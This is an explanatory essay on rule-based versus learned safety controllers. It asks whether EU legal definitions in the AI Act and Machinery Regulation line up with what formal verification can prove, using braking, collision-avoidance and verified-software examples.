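# Rule-based and learned controllers: does the legal line between them match what can be formally verified?

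## Controllers, specifications and proofs

A controller is a program that reads measurements of a machine and its surroundings and chooses the machine's next action. Controllers steer aircraft, brake cars and meter drugs into patients. In a rule-based controller, people write the decision steps. In a learned controller, people choose a general form, usually a neural network, and a training procedure sets its parameters from data or by trial and error. Several laws and certification regimes treat the two kinds differently, partly on the belief that trained software is harder to check. The strictest form of checking is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise requirement for every input in a stated range. If difficulty of checking is the reason for the legal line, the line should fall roughly where such proofs become difficult.

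### An automatic brake, written and trained

An automatic emergency brake can use either a rule-based or a learned controller. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the US road-safety regulator's rule on such brakes for new cars, describes sensors and sub-systems that detect an imminent crash and apply the brakes if the driver has not, or add force if the driver has braked too gently. The controller takes distance and speed from the sensors and sends a command to the brakes.

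An engineer can write this controller from school physics. A car moving at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate b, needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres. If the controller runs once every T seconds, a coasting car covers another vT metres before the next decision, so the controller must brake whenever the gap to a stationary obstacle is no more than v²/(2b) + vT. With a tenth of a second between decisions, the threshold is 27 metres. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives a fuller version for one car following another, in which the car ahead may brake at full force at any moment and the follower can rely only on a guaranteed minimum braking rate.

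The same researchers also trained a neural network for the job, by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) in a highway simulator. The network receives the positions and speeds of nearby cars and outputs three numbers, one each for braking, idling and accelerating. The car takes the action with the largest number. The researchers did not give the network a stopping-distance formula, so an engineer has to find out after training whether its weights amount to one. Some learned brakes use camera images as input. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) examines a brake whose network turns an image of the road directly into a braking force.

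### Four test controllers

Many real controllers are neither clearly rule-based nor clearly learned, and the best-documented cases come from aircraft collision avoidance. Four controllers cover the range: a hand-written rule, a table that an optimiser computed, a frozen network that imitates the table, and a network that keeps learning in use.

The braking rule above is a small hand-written rule. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which all large passenger aircraft must carry, is a large one. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and estimates the time to closest approach and the miss distance. If both are small, it models a climb and a descent, allowing the pilot five seconds to respond, and picks the direction that gives more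 separation. TCAS adds many heuristic rules and tuned parameters to this simple core. Although people wrote all of the logic, an earlier report from the same laboratory, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), acknowledges that it contains heuristic rules "whose justification has been lost", and that a recent attempt to correct one part had unanticipated effects on other parts.

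ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces the rules with a lookup table that stores a score for each possible action at every point on a grid of situations. People supply a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a set of penalties, large for a near collision and small for an unnecessary alert. An optimiser then computes the table by dynamic programming. It starts at the moment of possible collision, where the penalty for each situation is known, and works backwards one time step at a time. For each situation and each advisory, it averages the penalties of the situations that may follow, weighted by their likelihood, and it keeps the advisory with the lowest total. In 2012 this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

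For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, the tables grew too large for the onboard computers, so researchers trained neural networks to copy them. These networks are frozen, meaning that their weights no longer change once they are in use. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* that the networks only approximate the tables.

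The last controller keeps adjusting its weights while it works. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) argue in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that verification of such a controller must either account for the changes that new data will bring or proceed step by step as the system changes.

The hand-written rule and the network that is still learning are easy to classify, but the table is not. People wrote the costs and the procedure that produced its entries, but nobody wrote the entries themselves. In a 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues anticipated that this would make certification difficult, because an engineer may be unable to read the resulting logic directly and the safety community would therefore need confidence in the method that generated it. The table is also not obviously a product of machine learning, since the optimiser had no examples to imitate. But engineers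 can build the aircraft model from recorded operational data, and the method is then close to machine learning.

The frozen network is learned by any ordinary definition, because training set its weights. But it computes one fixed function, as the table does, and anyone with both can compare them entry by entry. Classifying controllers by origin may well separate the table from the network that copies it, while classifying them by whether their behaviour changes after release puts the two together.

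### The three parts of a proof

A proof about any of these controllers needs a specification, a model of the system, and an argument that covers every input. The specification states precisely what the controller must or must not do. The model describes both the controller and the machine it drives; engineers call the machine's part the plant model. Seshia and colleagues list nearly the same ingredients, with separate models for the system and its environment. A verification tool takes the specification and the model and returns yes or no, usually supporting a no with a counterexample, a specific run in which the requirement fails. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose the same division for AI systems in general, calling the parts the world model, safety specification and verifier.

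In a simple example from Prebet and colleagues, a car is p metres from a wall, and its controller can set the car's velocity v instantly.

- **Specification:** p stays above zero.
- **Model:** the position changes at rate v, and the controller runs again within T seconds.
- **Controller:** it may choose any v for which p + Tv is greater than zero. At 10 metres from the wall, with half a second between decisions, it may approach at any speed below 20 metres per second.

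Between two decisions, the car's position moves along a straight line from p to, at the furthest, p + Tv. Both ends are positive, so every point between them is too. The car ends the interval at a positive distance, as it began, so the same reasoning covers every later interval. The proof holds for infinitely many positions and velocities and for a trip of any length. It does not depend on how the controller chose v, so it applies to both a hand-written rule and a trained network, provided someone can show that they respect the inequality.

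Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The requirement in the American automatic braking rule, for example, is broader than its tests. In the 2023 proposal that led to the rule, NHTSA called for automatic braking at any forward speed above 10 km/h when a collision is imminent, including speeds above those it tests. The track tests ran up to 80 km/h without the driver braking and up to 100 km/h with the driver braking. Anyone who concludes from these tests that a car meets the requirement is assuming that its automatic braking works much the same at untested speeds.

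Long trials also rest on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that a car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening probably fails less than about once per million miles. (The usual 95 percent bound is looser, at about three failures per million miles.) That estimate may stop holding if other drivers get used to automated cars and grow more aggressive around them.

One advantage of testing over proof is that it uses the actual car. In a press release of November 24, 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA proposed moving the mandate's main deadline from 2029 to 2031. Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that current brakes do not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. A proof that assumed perfect distance readings would have missed the low-light failures.

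### Single decisions and whole journeys

An open-loop property is a requirement on a single decision, relating the controller's input to its output. For the brake, one such property is that the command is "brake" whenever the speed exceeds 15 metres per second and the gap is below 20 metres. A closed-loop property concerns what the controller and the machine do together over time, such as never touching the car ahead. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses a similar driving case, in which a network controlling a car must keep a safe distance over some period.

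*Closing the Loop* (2026) formally defines the closed-loop problem for neural networks. The definition includes a set of starting states, the equations of motion, the network, a time step, a number of steps, and a set of unsafe states for each step. A safety proof must show that no run from any of the starting states reaches an unsafe state. For the brake, the starting states might be all gaps above 60 metres at speeds up to 30 metres per second, the unsafe states might be all gaps of zero or less, and each run might last 100 steps of a tenth of a second.

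A controller can satisfy the open-loop property above and still let the car crash. At 30 metres per second, with the brakes assumed earlier, the car needs about 56 metres to stop. A controller that first brakes at a gap of 20 metres gives the required command every time but still hits the obstacle. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) makes this criticism of earlier work on verifying neural networks, in which designers chose the input-output properties by hand and did not check how the whole system behaved. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of an automated drug-delivery system, also notes that open-loop tools cannot establish safety over time.

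The wall example shows how to get from an open-loop property to a closed-loop guarantee. Its inequality, p + Tv > 0, is open-loop because it constrains one decision. But it comes from the plant model, and the argument about successive intervals turns it into a closed-loop guarantee with no time limit.

### Sound and complete methods

A verification method is sound if it never classifies an unsafe system as safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample.

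Suppose a tool has to show that a braking car always stops short of the obstacle. The true remaining gap is never less than 1 metre, but the tool works with rough bounds and can establish only that the gap lies between −0.5 and 6 metres. A sound tool will not certify the brake on these bounds, even though the brake is safe. If the tool stops there and reports "unknown", it is sound but incomplete. A complete tool would keep refining its bounds until the lower one rose above zero or, for a defective brake, until it found a speed and distance at which the car hits the obstacle. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returns "unknown" for every brake is sound. Track testing is unsound if a pass is treated as a verdict of safety, because a brake that fails only at an untested speed will pass.

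Both categories are open to learned controllers. *Vancomycert* lists Reluplex, a tool for networks built from simple piecewise-linear units, among the first to offer sound and complete verification of deep networks. However, the qualifier "given enough time" matters in practice. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) observes that computational limits often lead researchers to use sound but incomplete methods for networks in a control loop.

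### Four meanings of "verifiable"

People who call a system verifiable, or deny that it is, may be answering any of four questions: whether a verification method exists in principle, whether it finishes in practice, whether anyone can state the property to be proved, and whether the proof holds for the real machine. A controller can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Whether a verification procedure exists is a mathematical question. Seshia and colleagues require at a minimum that one can express the system, the environment and the property in a form for which, ideally, a decision procedure exists. No procedure can settle every question about every program, a limit that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936 and applies equally to hand-written code. An ordinary layered network, once frozen, is a fixed calculation with no open-ended loops, so in this respect it is easier to verify than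 many hand-written programs.

Whether a verification tool can finish in practice depends on how the number of cases grows. A braking rule with 20 independent yes-or-no conditions has about a million combinations, and one with 40 has about a trillion. A tool can sometimes treat most of them in bulk, depending on the controller's structure as well as its size.

Even when computing power is plentiful, stating the property to be proved can be the main obstacle. "Keep at least this distance from any object" is easy to write down. Seshia and colleagues contrast it with a specification for the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects, because nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain a person. They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle and leaving the recognition component without an exact specification. The proof then has a clear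 goal, but the model must describe how the camera's output relates to the road. A hand-written image recogniser would present the same difficulty.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) stresses that a safety proof applies to a physical system only to the extent that the model of that system is adequate. According to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), this matters more for robots than for ordinary software, because designers know how the machine running a conventional program behaves but only partly know the environment in which a robot operates.

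Prebet and colleagues found that their written specification did not match even their simulator. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's default configuration it lowered a target speed by one notch. A car moving at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 therefore received a new target of 15 and sped up. Their proof applied to the specification but not to that simulator, so they had to train a new network under settings that matched the specification.

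Hand-written rules can also fail when an assumption behind them is false. The TCAS logic assumed that pilots follow its advisories. Over Überlingen, Germany, on July 1, 2002, one pilot descended on instructions from the ground while TCAS was advising a climb. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the logic did not reverse the other aircraft's advisory when it needed to, and the two collided. A proof that assumed pilots follow advisories would not have covered that encounter.

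## Where law separates programmed from machine-learned systems

Two European Union laws distinguish between programmed and trained software. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system. The Machinery Regulation covers factory machines, mobile robots and most other equipment with powered moving parts. From January 20, 2027, it will require an outside assessor for certain safety software that uses machine learning. The two laws word the distinction differently, so a frozen neural network, which no longer learns after training, may count as AI under one and as ordinary software under the other.

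### The definition in the AI Act

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect its surroundings. Outputs include predictions, recommendations and decisions, so a braking command counts as one.

Which systems the Act covers depends largely on the words "may" and "infers" in its definition. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, issued in final form on July 29, 2025, read "may" as making adaptation after deployment optional. A system whose behaviour never changes in use can still be an AI system, so freezing a network's weights does not take the network outside the Act.

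Engineers usually use "inference" to mean a trained network processing a new input. The Commission, relying on recital 12, also uses it for the building phase, when a technique derives a model or algorithm from data or encoded knowledge. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law. They guide courts in reading the articles but impose no duties themselves.) Recital 12 lists machine learning, which works from data, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which work from facts and rules that experts have written down. The Commission's examples of the latter include expert systems and "search and optimisation methods".

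The same recital excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The braking rule built on v²/(2b) clearly fits this description, because people chose every step and the program only does the arithmetic. But the Commission counts an expert system for medical diagnosis as AI, even though people supplied its rules, because it reasons from them to new conclusions. A program can therefore fall under the Act even if people wrote its rules. TCAS fits the exclusion less clearly than the braking rule does, because it compares alternatives before it advises.

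### What the Commission leaves out

The guidelines exclude four kinds of software from the definition. One is basic data processing, where software follows fixed instructions with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of its lifecycle, as in a database query or a sales dashboard. Another is classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for problems too hard to solve exactly. The Commission's example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position with a formula. A third is simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

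The remaining exclusion, for mathematical optimisation, covers systems that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods, including some with trained parts. One example is a weather model in which a learned component replaces the equations of cloud physics. Another is a satellite system in which a learned model predicts network traffic and allocates power and bandwidth.

This exclusion probably does not cover the ACAS Xu networks, though there is some doubt because they approximate an optimiser's table. The Commission excludes learned models that approximate functions in optimisation problems while maintaining performance, and a manufacturer could argue that this describes the networks exactly. But the exclusion probably covers only models that help an optimiser run faster, whereas an ACAS Xu network replaces the optimiser's output in flight and determines the advisory. The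 guidelines also present supervised learning, in which a system trains on inputs paired with correct outputs, as a standard case of AI, and engineers trained the ACAS Xu networks this way.

The optimiser's table is harder to classify. Nobody wrote its entries, so it does not consist only of rules that people defined, and optimisation appears on the Commission's list of AI techniques. On the other hand, dynamic programming dates from the 1950s, and the Commission treats many years of settled use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. Once aboard the aircraft, the table is a stored list. The Commission's guidelines do not settle the question and are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the law authoritatively.

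### The amendments of July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which revised the Act and took effect on July 27, left the definition of an AI system unchanged. During the debate, an industry submission titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* had asked legislators to explain how adaptivity works as a core characteristic of AI. The regulation added codes for describing what an assessment body is qualified to assess, and one covers "AI systems based on search and optimisation". This slightly supports counting the optimiser's table as AI, though the code presupposes that a system already meets the definition.

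The amendments also redefined "safety component", a term that helps determine which AI systems count as high-risk. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not fulfil a safety function, but it still qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone. A controller for emergency braking meets the definition whether its makers programmed it by hand or trained it on data.

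The larger change for machinery is that most of the AI Act's duties no longer apply directly to machines, because legislators moved the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the Act's annex. The Commission must instead write matching requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French body that follows occupational risks, describes the Regulation as now the primary technical framework for AI with a safety function in a machine. Similarly, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

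The amendments did not change the Machinery Regulation's own wording on machine learning, so manufacturers will have to apply two concepts under machinery law, "AI system" and "self-evolving behaviour".

### Outside assessment for "self-evolving" machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets stricter procedures for products listed in Annex I. Part A of that annex has six entries, four of which are mechanical, including vehicle servicing lifts and cartridge-operated impact tools. The fifth covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and the sixth covers machines with built-in systems that behave this way. Both apply only where the learned system ensures a safety function. If a separate hand-written monitor performed that function, a manufacturer might argue that neither entry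 covered the learned part.

For a machine that is not in Annex I, the manufacturer checks its own product and declares that it complies. For a machine in Part A of that annex, the manufacturer must instead use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The notified body may examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or examine each unit. The European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, describes third-party assessment as compulsory for all six categories.

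Hand-written safety software may also need an outside assessor. Part B of the annex includes "logic units to ensure safety functions", and a manufacturer of these may assess its own product only if it follows official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. If no such standards exist, or if the manufacturer chooses another design, a notified body must take part. Products in Part A, by contrast, need a notified body even when the manufacturer follows a standard.

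Recital 55 is the closest counterpart to the AI Act's exclusion for human-written rules. In it, EU legislators limited third-party assessment of safety software to self-evolving systems that use machine learning, leaving out software "incapable of learning or evolving" and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions".

Two limits on outside assessment reduce the burden on a Part A manufacturer. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), guidance that the assessors agreed among themselves, a notified body examines only the embedded learning system, not the whole machine. A manufacturer also does not need a second outside assessment merely because its machine contains a safety component that the supplier has already had certified.

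Under the Regulation, control systems with self-evolving behaviour also must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. They must record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year, and it must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe. An engineer could specify the movement limit as a set of permitted positions, and "the machine never leaves this set" is then a closed-loop property. But the Regulation does not require a proof, and its rule that errors in the control logic must not create hazards applies to every control system, including hand-written ones. The Part A entries therefore affect who does the checking much more than what the checker has to show.

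### Whether a frozen network is self-evolving

The Regulation's 38 numbered definitions do not include "self-evolving behaviour". The term plainly covers a network that keeps adjusting its weights in use, but lawyers and assessors disagree about whether it covers one whose weights the manufacturer fixed after training, before the network was put into use.

Intertek (2025), a company that sells testing and certification, argues for a broad reading. It says the unpredictability and complexity that concern regulators come from training, whether or not the system keeps learning after deployment. On this view, the evolution took place during training and its results appear during operation. Intertek concludes that most machine-learning components will probably have to meet the stricter requirements.

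The wording of recital 55 gives some support to the reading that a frozen network needs third-party assessment. Under the recital, software escapes that assessment if it both cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network arguably meets the first condition, but an assessor could say that it fails the second, because nobody programmed its decisions in the ordinary sense.

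Other passages favour a narrow reading of "self-evolving". Manufacturers must assess hazards that may arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour, and a frozen network's behaviour does not evolve. The rules on control systems mention a "learning phase" and restrict changes that a machine makes to its own settings. Also, if every trained system were self-evolving, the term would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches", which appears beside it in the annex.

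The drafting history supports both readings. *The interplay between the new Machinery Regulation and artificial intelligence* (2022), an account of the negotiations on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports a proposed amendment that would have limited the rules to AI systems that can evolve during regular operation, excluding static ones. The final entries omit this wording, which would have settled the question. Supporters of the broad reading can argue that legislators declined the limit, while opponents can argue that legislators achieved much the same result with "self-evolving" and recital 55.

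The text seems to favor the narrow reading, but official guidance has not yet settled the question. IBF Solutions, an Austrian software firm, tracks the Commission's forthcoming guide in its *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. On November 11, 2026, it reported that the first four chapters were out, covering tampering and cybersecurity, seating, vibration and overhead power lines. The editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. Even the finished guide will not be binding, so until a court rules, a cautious manufacturer of a frozen network may prefer to pay for an outside assessment.

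### The reasons legislators gave

Under the old Machinery Directive, a product went on the strict list because its use was dangerous or because it had a critical protective function. Recital 54 of the Regulation adds a new ground for listing, which is that some ways of building a machine may increase the risk regardless of its use. It names four characteristics of self-evolving systems: data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity.

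Only data dependency, the first of these, comes close to separating learned controllers from the rest. Connectivity has nothing to do with how a controller makes its decisions. A hand-written emergency brake acts as autonomously as a trained one. Opacity is a matter of degree, and both TCAS and the optimiser's table have some of it. The table can also depend on data, if its aircraft model draws on recorded flights. A frozen network is still data-dependent and opaque, so the reasons in recital 54 fit the broad reading better than the text of the annex does.

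Another concern during the preparation of the law was whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of a machine-learning application before selling it. This concern has more to do with verification, and it gives a much stronger reason to single out the network that is still learning than the frozen one. A controller that learns in use may behave a year later in ways that no assessor could have examined at the time of sale. The frozen network's whole input-output function already exists on the day of sale, although analysing it may be slow.

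Under the Regulation's general test, a category belongs in Part A if it carries a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty in the existing methods of risk assessment. These conditions depend on the state of engineering knowledge at the time. The Commission can move a category from Part A to Part B as that knowledge improves, so good standards for verifying frozen networks could in principle lead to a lighter procedure.

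The AI Act has wider aims. When legislators amended it in 2026, they listed the risks specific to AI as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. Several of these matter for verification, but proving that a vehicle stops in time involves nothing comparable to bias in a recruitment system. Because the Act's definition has to work for both recruitment software and brakes, it is unlikely to match the limits of proof methods for controllers.

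A legal line could also be based on predictability. One example comes from autonomous weapons, which the Machinery Regulation excludes. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The result of that test depends on how a system behaves in the circumstances of its use, so a hand-written controller could fail it and a frozen network with a narrow task could pass. The test's weakness is that someone has to decide how much prediction is sufficient.

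### The four controllers under each law

The Machinery Regulation would not cover any of the four test controllers in its original role, because road vehicles and aircraft have their own laws. The table below therefore assumes that a manufacturer uses each controller to prevent a driverless warehouse truck from causing collisions.

| Controller | AI system under the AI Act? | "Self-evolving" under the Machinery Regulation? |
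|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | No for a simple braking rule; less certain for a large rule set that reasons about alternatives | No, though a notified body may still be needed if the rule runs in a safety logic unit |
| Table computed by an optimiser | **Unclear.** Optimisation is on the list of AI techniques, but long-established methods may count as basic data processing | Probably not. The table cannot change itself, and its optimiser did not learn from examples |
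| Frozen network that copies the table | Probably yes, with some doubt because of the exclusion for learned approximations | **Unclear.** The text leans towards no, the stated reasons towards yes |
| Network that keeps learning in use | Yes | Yes |

The laws are clear about the two ends of the range. In the middle, they may treat the table and its copy differently even where both would give the truck the same commands.

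### Consistency and cost

The Commission's exclusions arguably follow no single principle. The Commission excludes basic data processing because of what the software does. It excludes simple prediction because of its modest performance, while conceding that such systems may technically use machine learning. For optimisation, it considers both the age of the method and the purpose of saving computing time.

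The examples are hard to reconcile. A chess program that searches through moves falls outside the definition, even though "search" is among the techniques that bring a program inside it. The satellite system is in effect a learned controller, since it predicts demand and sets power levels accordingly, but the Commission excludes it, partly because it performs about as well as older methods. A robot arm that learned to grasp by trial and error is included. To tell whether the satellite system or the robot arm is harder to verify, one would need to know the size of each network, the property to be verified and the equations of the physical system being controlled, none of which affects the classification.

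There is a good case for accepting some inconsistency in the legal line if it is easy to apply. About 98 percent of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the Regulation's recitals, and few of them employ specialists in formal verification. If the law classified controllers by whether a proof was feasible, a company would have to attempt the proof before it knew which rules applied. Feasibility also depends on the property being proved and the tools available, so the release of a faster verifier could change a controller's category. By contrast, a company can usually find out quickly from its own engineers whether they trained a component.

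This defence works better for a simple line than for the ones the EU has adopted. The Commission warns against applying its definition mechanically and rules out an exhaustive list of the systems it covers or excludes, so a company with an unusual product may still need a lawyer. "Self-evolving behaviour" is no easier to apply, because nobody has defined it.

Two simpler tests are whether training determined any of the controller's parameters and whether its behaviour can change after release. The US Federal Aviation Administration uses roughly the second to separate "learned" from "learning" AI. Both tests are easy to apply, and they give different results for only one of the four test controllers, the frozen network.

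## What can be proved about hand-written controllers

European law treats a simple braking rule as the easy case. If this is because hand-written controllers are easier to check, engineers should be able to verify them fairly routinely. They have verified some large ones, including an Airbus's flight-control software and a driverless metro line's safety software. In theory, though, verification is more limited for hand-written programs than for frozen networks.

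### Limits in principle

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, applies to any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, such as "never releases the brake". It shows that no tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has that property. The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains an if-statement.

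For any program P, a programmer can write a second program that runs P with its commands disconnected and then releases the brake. The second program releases the brake if and only if P finishes. If such a tool existed for the brake, checking the second program with it would therefore reveal whether P finishes, and Turing had already shown that no procedure can do this for every program.

Useful verification tools are possible despite Rice's theorem. A tool that sometimes returns "unknown" can be sound, and an engineer can prove properties of a particular program. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no onboard computer has. In principle, a tool could check every state of a finite computer, but ten 32-bit variables alone have about 10⁹⁶ possible combinations of values, too many to check one by one.

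The theorem does not rule out verifying a single decision of a frozen network, because the network has no open-ended loops. For a ReLU network, whose units output the larger of zero and a weighted sum, the basic verification problem is NP-complete. Procedures for solving it exist, but every known one can take exponentially long.

A closed-loop proof must also cover the machine's motion. The usual model is a hybrid automaton, which switches between a finite set of modes, such as a car's coasting and braking, and has a law for how continuous quantities change in each mode. The safety question is whether the system can reach an unsafe state from its starting states. *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1995) identifies where this question stops being decidable. For most kinds of hybrid automaton, no procedure can always answer it.

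Timed automata, in which every continuous quantity is a clock that runs at the same constant speed, remain decidable. In a larger decidable class, each quantity can change at any rate within a fixed range. In the 1998 journal version of the paper, Henzinger and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve. Such systems remain decidable as long as the automaton never compares two quantities that follow different rates, and a quantity receives a new value whenever its permitted range of rates changes. The proof translates a system with n such quantities into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks, for which a procedure already existed.

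Physical systems rarely meet the second condition. The water level in a real tank, for example, does not jump when someone turns the valve. Relaxing the condition even slightly can make reachability undecidable, as Henzinger and colleagues proved for timed automata with a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause.

The earlier example of a car approaching a wall also breaks the second condition, because the car's position carries over when its speed changes, but its safety proof took only a few lines. Undecidability means that no single procedure can decide every system in a class, though many of those systems may still be easy to verify. The difficulty comes from combining switching with motion, so replacing a hand-written controller with a trained one does not remove it.

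### Proving that a program cannot crash

The most automated proofs about hand-written control code concern run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array or producing a number too large to store. Souyris and Delmas explain in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that the behaviour of a program written in C is undefined after such an error. Any other guarantee about the program therefore holds only if no such error occurs.

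Airbus has used Astrée to prove this. Astrée is a static analyser, which examines a program without running it. It follows a range containing every possible value through the code, whereas a test follows only one value. Suppose a braking program computes v²/(2b) with speeds from 0 to 60 metres per second and braking rates from 6 to 10 metres per second squared. The result must lie between 0 and 300 metres, and the division is safe. If the range for b included zero, the analyser would raise an alarm.

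The method is sound because the ranges always contain the true values, but it can raise false alarms. Suppose a program copies x into y and then divides by 1 + x − y, where x lies between 0 and 10. The divisor is always 1, but an analyser that tracks only ranges does not record that y equals x. It therefore calculates that the divisor lies between −9 and 11 and warns of a possible division by zero. An analyser that also tracks the relation between x and y avoids this false alarm.

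According to *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the project page at ENS, the French university where researchers developed the tool, Astrée proved automatically in November 2003 that no run-time error could occur in the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340. The program had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took an hour and twenty minutes on an ordinary PC. From 2004, the developers extended the tool to the flight-control code of the A380.

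The running time leaves out much of the effort. Astrée's first main applications came two years into the project, and its developers had specialised it for a particular family of programs. Souyris and Delmas, who worked at Airbus, add that engineers must eliminate the remaining false alarms by further tuning.

The absence of run-time errors is also a narrow property. A flight-control program that ignored the pilot's inputs and always sent zero to the control surfaces would satisfy it.

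### Building the proof along with the code

The B method is a way of proving that a program does what its designers specified. Developers begin with a mathematical specification and turn it into code in stages, a process called refinement. At each stage they must prove that the more detailed version still satisfies the more abstract one.

Le Rail (2021), a French railway magazine, illustrates this with an emergency brake for trains. The specification treats the train and a forbidden zone as sets of positions along the track, and the brake must be on if and only if the sets overlap. A computer cannot conveniently store every position in a set, so the refinement replaces the sets with whole numbers and the overlap test with comparisons. If the train stretches from r to f and the zone from a to b, the condition becomes r ≤ b and a ≤ f.

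A developer might mistakenly check only whether either end of the train lies in the zone. If the train covers metres 100 to 220 and the zone covers metres 150 to 180, neither end is in the zone, but the train is standing across it. Tests might never include a train longer than the zone. A proof would fail at this step, because the developer has to show that the comparison detects overlap correctly for all start and end positions of the train and zone.

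Developers used the method for the driverless trains of Paris metro line 14, which opened in 1998. Atelier B (2001), a presentation named after the method's software tool, reports that the safety-critical core has 115,000 lines of B and 86,000 lines of code in the Ada programming language. The Ada code runs on the trains and beside the track. The developers had to prove 27,800 statements, called proof obligations, which together establish that the code meets its specification. After completing the proof, they found no bugs in this code in testing or in service.

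Much of the refinement was manual. Le Rail reports that tools later automated a large part of it, deriving 75 percent of the detailed model for New York's Canarsie Line from the abstract one. But people still had to write the abstract model. The method also suits projects that start from scratch, since a company with a million lines of existing code would have to rebuild that code.

### A full proof of an operating-system kernel

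seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program that divides a computer's memory and processor time among all the others. Controllers can run on seL4, although it is not a controller itself, and its verification became a standard measure of how much work a complete proof takes.

Klein (2009) describes a proof of functional correctness, meaning that the C code always follows an abstract specification of how the kernel should behave. The guarantee covers more than the absence of crashes. If a program asks the kernel for memory, for example, the code must respond exactly as specified.

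The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, a language close to the processor's own instructions. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, reports verifying 7,500 lines of the C code with about 200,000 lines of proof, or roughly 27 lines of proof for each line of code. People wrote the proof by hand, and a computer checked it.

Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that proving the kernel correct took 20 person-years. Trustworthy Systems gives about 25 person-years for the whole project, including design, documentation and programming. Some of that time went into research and tools that later projects could reuse.

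According to the journal article *seL4*, the first proof assumed that the compiler (which translates C into machine instructions), the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the kernel were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a later proof that the machine instructions correctly implement the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. It also describes a proof that the kernel enforces its access controls, which shows that the specification itself has a useful security property.

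Line 14's safety core was about ten times as large as seL4 by lines of code, and the A340 program was larger still. But the three projects proved different things, so their sizes alone do not show which method is best. The metro and kernel projects each needed people to write a full specification, while Astrée needed no description of what the aircraft should do.

### AI-written proofs in 2026

Few companies can afford 20 person-years for a program of a few thousand lines. In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would change this. A language model can write a proof, and a small, trusted program can check it. If the model makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again, so the result is reliable even if the model isn't.

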